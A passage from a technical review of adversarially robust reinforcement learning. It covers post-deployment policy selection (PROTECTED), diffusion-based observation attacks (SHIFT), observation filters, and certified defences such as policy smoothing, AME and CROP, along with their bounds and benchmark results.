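After deployment, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each episode, with equal probabilities at first. After the episode, it divides the total reward by the probability of drawing that policy and adds the result to the policy's score. The division makes up for the episodes in which the agent used other policies. For example, a reward of 4,000 from a policy drawn with probability 0.2 adds 20,000 to that policy's score. Policies with higher scores become more likely to be drawn in the next episode, but the networks don't change.

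The price of learning this way is called regret, the reward lost compared with using the best policy in the set from the start. With K policies and T episodes, the average regret per episode is at most

2H√(K log K / T)

where H is the highest possible total reward in an episode. With 5 policies and 800 episodes, this is about 0.20H. Reducing it to 0.05H would take 12,800 episodes. The bound holds even if the attacker keeps changing its behaviour, but it compares the agent only with the policies in its set. If all five are poor, the agent can have low regret and still perform badly.

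In practice, the agent learned faster than the bound suggests. Against attackers that didn't change, it reliably found its best policy within 800 episodes. With five policies, PROTECTED scored 7,095 on HalfCheetah without an attack, nearly as much as ordinary PPO. On Walker under PA-AD, it scored 5,803, compared with 2,722 for WocaR-PPO. WocaR-PPO beat PROTECTED in only one comparison, HalfCheetah under SA-RL. PROTECTED needed no more than three policies to beat the earlier methods under PA-AD, although training took about twice as long as for PA-ATLA or WocaR-RL.

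Liu and colleagues also proved two limits on what any such method can achieve:

- **Learning after deployment:** No algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best of all possible policies, rather than the best in a small set, within a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. This is true even if the attacker can replace each state with only one false alternative.
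- **Preparing policies in advance:** In one task with just two states and two actions, any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short of the best possible response to some attacker by at least a quarter of the highest reward for a single step. Here H is also the number of steps, so a ten-step episode would require at least 1,024 policies to avoid this gap.

The proof of the first limit assumes that an attacker can make very different situations look alike. Small sensor errors may not allow this, so practical tasks could be easier.

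PROTECTED also requires a reliable measure of reward after deployment and an operator who can tolerate some failed episodes. A program that plays Pong meets both requirements. A self-driving car can't try five policies over hundreds of trips to find out which one avoids crashes, and an attacker who can falsify the reward could steer the agent towards its worst policy.

Another approach is to train a single policy for many attack strengths. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. Its method adjusts the attack to the situation, because an agent that always fails learns nothing. For example, an attack that would be harmless in an open field may leave a robot no chance of crossing a narrow bridge.

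In each state, the attacker uses the greatest strength that still lets the agent earn its worst-case reward plus a chosen share, α, of the difference between that and its normal reward. If the agent could earn 100 normally and 20 under the strongest attack, α = 0.6 means that it must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A neural network estimates these rewards during training. On HalfCheetah, the only robot in the tests, α = 0.6 worked best. This agent earned more than agents trained at fixed or random attack strengths, both with and without an attack. Schott and colleagues did not compare the method with PROTECTED or the other Maryland methods in their main experiments.

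### Attacks that change what a picture shows

SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN prepare an agent for images in which every pixel is slightly wrong. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked both methods with images that look natural but show something false. In a driving simulator, for example, the attack can remove a pedestrian from the camera's view of a crossing.

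The attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model learns from ordinary play what the next image should look like. During an attack, SHIFT steers the model towards an image that will make the victim choose a bad action, while a second network helps keep the image realistic. The attacker needs to know the true state and the victim's policy.

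In Pong, SHIFT cut the scores of both SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN from 21 to about −21, even when it altered only a quarter of the images. It timed its attacks using the same measure of critical states that WocaR-RL uses for defence. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, both agents scored about 20 when SHIFT altered every image. An ordinary agent scored 34 without an attack and as little as 1 under SHIFT, so the training gave some protection in that game.

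SHIFT's images aren't bound by the pixel budget that these defences assume, so the results don't contradict the earlier scores. But they show that good performance within a small pixel budget is little indication of how an agent will handle a convincing fake. The SHIFT paper left PA-ATLA, GRAD and PROTECTED out of its main tests on the grounds that such methods don't scale to images. That claim is too strong for PA-ATLA, since the WocaR-RL team had trained a PA-ATLA agent on BankHeist, where it scored 757 under PA-AD.

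An operator can also leave the agent unchanged and try to clean up its observations, but SHIFT defeated this kind of defence too. An agent that used its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true screen scored between −9.8 and −20.6 in Pong, depending on the version of the attack.

Simpler filters can do more harm than an attack. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) benchmarked six of them on a simulated lunar lander and a highway driving task. Under one attack, an unprotected DQN lander kept an average of 79 per cent of its normal score across several attack strengths. With a filter that clipped unusual sensor readings, its score became negative. Averaging the last few observations was the most reliable filter on the lander, but it nearly halved one highway agent's score. Mohan and colleagues did not rerun any of the training methods described here, and they leave adversarial training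 for future work.

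## Guarantees that hold against every attack within a limit

An agent that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one, as SA-PPO's Ant agent did against PA-AD. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. If an agent's certified score is 0.6, no attacker within the budget can push its average score below 0.6, however much the attacker knows or computes. But the guarantee does not cover attacks that exceed the budget, and the certified score may be well below what the agent achieves under any real attack.

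### Certifying actions and certifying reward

The simplest certificates cover one decision at a time. They give a distance within which no change to the observation can alter the agent's action. If the attacker's changes stay within that distance at every step of an episode, the total reward stays the same.

This reasoning fails once the attacker can alter a single action, because the game may then move to a state it would not otherwise have reached, where the certificates for the original states do not apply. Restoring the guarantee requires following every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are over a million sequences.

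Certifying every action is also stricter than necessary, since many wrong actions do no harm. And a robot's motor commands are continuous, so almost any change to its observation shifts them slightly. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the total reward instead and let the attacker change some actions.

### How policy smoothing works

Their method, policy smoothing, adds random noise to each observation before the agent chooses its action. The noise for each number in the observation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The agent also trains with this noise so that it learns to cope with it.

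The noise masks the attacker's changes. If an attacker shifts a sensor reading by 0.1 while the noise typically shifts it by 0.5, the agent receives much the same range of readings with or without the attack. An agent that usually succeeds with noisy readings must therefore succeed fairly often under attack.

Suppose the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Success can mean winning a round or reaching any chosen score. Under every attack with a whole-episode budget of B, it succeeds with probability at least

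Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28. If the budget is half the size of the noise (B/σ = 0.5), the guaranteed success rate is Φ(0.78), or about 0.78. The guaranteed rate falls to about 0.61 when B/σ = 1 and about 0.24 when B/σ = 2.

More noise lowers B/σ but also makes the agent's task harder. In the case where B/σ = 1, doubling σ improves the guarantee only if the agent's success rate without an attack stays above about 0.78.

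For games with more than two outcomes, the bound applies separately to the probability of reaching each possible score. Adding up these guaranteed probabilities gives a lower limit on the average score. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent's network or the rules of the game.

### Attackers who react to earlier steps

Smoothing was already an established defence for image classifiers, where the attacker changes one picture. The proof compares two bell curves of the same shape, one centred on the original picture and the other on the altered one. The more the curves overlap, the less the attack can achieve.

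In a game, the attacker can learn from the agent's last action. If a Pong paddle moves up unexpectedly, the move reveals something about the noise in the last observation, and the attacker can use that to choose the next change. The second change then depends on the noise at the first step. As a result, the attacked observations from both steps together no longer form a shifted copy of the original bell curve, so the classifier proof doesn't apply.

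Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof by extending the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933 about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. In smoothing proofs, the lemma identifies the worst case: among all events with probability p before the attack, it finds the one that the attack makes least likely. The adaptive version covers attackers who react, in four steps:

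1. An attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one of the random choices does as much harm as the average. It is enough to consider attackers who follow a fixed rule.
2. In the worst case, using the whole budget never weakens an attack.
3. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the combined length of the attacker's changes. An attacker who spends the last of the budget over two steps could do the same worst-case harm by spending it all at the earlier one.
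4. Repeating the third step moves the entire budget to the first observation, and indeed to a single number in it.

At the first step, the attacker has nothing to react to, so the two distributions are again bell curves of the same shape, a distance B apart. The formula above follows from this.

Using the entire allowed perturbation at the start would be a poor plan in Pong, because the ball is usually far from the paddle, but the lemma describes the worst case over all possible games and policies. In one worst-case game, which lasts a single step, the agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. An attacker who raises that number by B cuts the success rate to exactly the guaranteed level. The bound is therefore tight, and a better guarantee would need further assumptions about the task.

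### What the certificates guaranteed in tests

The team tested policy smoothing on four tasks. In Cartpole, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A shortened Pong ended after one point, typically about 100 steps, and the agent scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Freeway ran for 250 steps at its harder setting. In Mountain Car, the only task with continuous actions, the car had 999 steps to reach the top of the hill.

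Both Atari games included some randomness in how the agent's actions took effect. Without it, an agent could become perfectly robust to false observations by memorising a winning sequence of moves and ignoring the screen, which would make the games useless as a test of robustness.

For each task, the team ran the smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes without an attack and calculated the guaranteed average score with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem is exact, but the agent's success rate without an attack is an estimate, so there is a small chance that lucky episodes made the guarantee too high.

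The team also attacked undefended agents with a method that reserves its budget for moments when a wrong action would do the most harm. In one-round Pong, and in Cartpole at large budgets, the smoothed agents' guaranteed scores were higher than the undefended agents' actual scores under attack. The team claims this only for these two tasks.

The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The guarantee may be too cautious for these games, or the attack may have been weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because the attacker can't predict the noise that the agent will draw, and a change that would usually cause a wrong action may fail with that particular noise.

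The method's certificates became too weak to be useful on a full game of Pong. The worst case in the proof is a game in which one early change can ruin all later rewards. In Pong, losing one point barely affects the next, so an attacker has to keep attacking to lower the total score. The attack budget needed for this grows with the square root of the number of points played, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. A useful certificate for a long game would have to account for this near-independence between points, which the general proof doesn't do.

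### Comparing budgets

Most attacks and defences in this field use a per-step budget, so their results need converting before they can be compared with a whole-episode certificate. For example, one Pong frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so 100 frames have 705,600. If an attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, the whole-episode size of the attack is √705,600 = 840 times that amount.

| Change to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Whole-episode size over 100 steps |
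|---|---|
| 0.0002, PA-AD's budget on Pong | 0.17 |
| 1/255, one brightness level | 3.3 |
| 3/255, WocaR-RL's test budget | 9.9 |

These figures apply when the attacker changes each frame once, as it arrives, as in Kumar and colleagues' tests. The figures would double if the attacker could also alter the agent's three stored frames again at every step.

Keeping B/σ at 1 requires noise as large as the budget. Noise of 0.17 makes a Pong screen grainy, but noise of 3.3 would hide the picture, because pixels range only from 0 to 1. Policy smoothing could therefore plausibly certify a Pong agent for one round against changes as small as PA-AD's, but not against a change of one brightness level to every pixel.

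A whole-episode certificate also covers attacks that a limit of 0.0002 per pixel would forbid. With B = 0.17, the attacker may concentrate the whole attack on one frame, changing each of its pixels by 0.002 or a single pixel by 0.17.

### False messages from teammates

Agents that work as a team often share what they observe. An attacker who takes over a teammate's radio can send any message, so a certificate that assumes small changes to each message doesn't help. A certificate can instead assume a limit on how many messages are false.

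Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, a collaboration between Huang, Feizi and researchers at JPMorgan. Their method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), assumes that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false, but the agent doesn't need to know which ones.

During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and a few honest messages chosen at random. After deployment, it works out what it would do given each subset of that size from the messages it receives. If its actions are discrete, it takes the action it would choose for the most subsets. If they are continuous, it takes the median of each component of the resulting actions.

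Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them false, computes an action from each pair of messages, and takes the median. Of the 28 pairs, 15 contain only honest messages. Since these are a majority, the median must lie between the lowest and highest actions computed from them, whatever the other 13 pairs produce. With subsets of three, only 20 of the 56 contain only honest messages, and the false messages could move the median anywhere. Larger subsets give the agent more information for each action but are more likely to include a false message.

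With a majority vote, the 13 contaminated pairs might all favour the same bad action while the clean pairs split their votes. The certificate therefore also requires the winning action to have at least 14 votes, which ensures that at least one clean pair chose it. The agent can check the vote count at every step.

The certificate links the agent's actions to those it would choose based on honest messages, but those actions may not be good. If the condition on votes holds throughout an episode, the agent's total reward is at least the lowest it could have earned without an attack by acting on a random subset of messages at each step. That minimum may be low if some honest messages are uninformative.

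With continuous actions, even good suggestions can have a bad median. If some honest messages suggest driving at 40 miles per hour and others at 50, then 45 is probably safe. But if some suggest steering left around an obstacle and others right, the median could be straight ahead. The reward guarantee for continuous actions therefore subtracts a penalty from the agent's normal value:

(ε_R + γV_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

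Here ε_R and ε_P measure how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can differ between actions in the permitted range, and V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99, the penalty exceeds V_max once ε_P is above about 0.01, so this guarantee is informative only when the permitted actions have almost the same effects.

Sun and colleagues tested AME on two main tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors search for food of their own colour and tell teammates where to find theirs. In InventoryManager, ten distributors share data on customer demand to decide how much of three products to stock. In both tasks, the agents considered messages in pairs, which protects the median against up to two false messages. Some attackers followed simple rules, such as reporting the most popular product as the least popular, while others used reinforcement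 learning to find the most harmful messages.

With one or two false messages, AME agents earned about as much as they did without an attack. Agents without a defence lost much of their reward and sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages. Training against a learned attacker, as in ATLA, didn't help, apparently because the agents couldn't adapt to messages that could change without limit. With three false messages, AME's guarantee no longer applied, but its agents still did better than both the undefended agents and those trained against an attacker.

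Considering every subset takes a lot of computation in large teams. An agent can use a random sample of subsets instead, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. In FoodCollector, using even a single random pair led to more reward under attack than the other two methods.

### Certificates from other groups

Two groups outside Maryland have developed related certificates against false observations. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), led from the University of Illinois, certifies both actions and total reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies a measure of reward that penalises unreliable agents.

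| Method | What it certifies | What it limits | Main test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Average total reward | Total change over an episode | Cartpole, one-round Pong, Freeway, Mountain Car |
| AME | Actions, and from them reward | Number of false messages | FoodCollector, InventoryManager |
| CROP | Each action, and total reward | Change at each step | Cartpole, Pong, Freeway, highway driving |
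| Li and colleagues | Total reward, adjusted for risk | Total change over an episode | Cartpole, Lunar Lander, machine replacement |

To certify an action, CROP averages the agent's rating of each action over many noisy copies of the observation. The larger the gap between the two highest averages, the larger the change to the observation the agent can withstand. For example, if ratings range from 0 to 1 and the two highest averages are 0.7 and 0.5, no change shorter than about 0.26σ can alter the action, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

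CROP has two main ways to certify total reward. One adds noise throughout the episode and gives a bound of the same form as policy smoothing's. With a limit of ε at each of H steps, ε√H replaces B. The proof treats the attacker's changes as a fixed sequence, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for attackers who react.

The other way is to search through every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause and find the one with the lowest reward. This gives a tighter limit when the attacker can change only a few actions, but it works only if the environment itself involves no chance.

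Wu and colleagues applied CROP to agents from nine training methods. RADIAL-DQN had the strongest certificates on Freeway and SA-DQN on Pong. Agents generally had much weaker certificates on Pong. Most could handle noise of only about 0.01 to 0.03 there, while the team tested Freeway with noise of up to 1. In Pong, the search gave a non-zero guarantee only for small changes. Some agents that scored the same under a real attack had very different certificates.

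Li and colleagues, at the University of Houston, address a weakness of average reward, which treats a reliable agent and an erratic one alike if their averages match. They certify

(1/β) log E[exp(βX)]

where X is the total reward and β is a negative number. An agent that always earns 1 scores 1 on this measure. An agent that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average, but with β = −0.6 it scores only 0.72.

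Like policy smoothing, the method adds noise, and it calculates the lowest score over a set of possible outcomes broad enough to include every allowed attack. Its derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, which the adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma shows is the worst case.

The team also used β during training, to make agents more cautious. Moderate caution generally raised the certified scores, even when the certificate did not account for risk, but too much lowered them. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the scores improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

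Machine replacement, in which the agent decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out, may show why. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious agent wastes money on repairs the machine doesn't need yet.

The improvement was greatest at large budgets, where the guarantees are weakest. Budgets on Lunar Lander ran up to 1, which is 20 times the noise of 0.05. At that ratio, policy smoothing's formula would guarantee a success rate of almost zero for an agent with a 90 per cent success rate.
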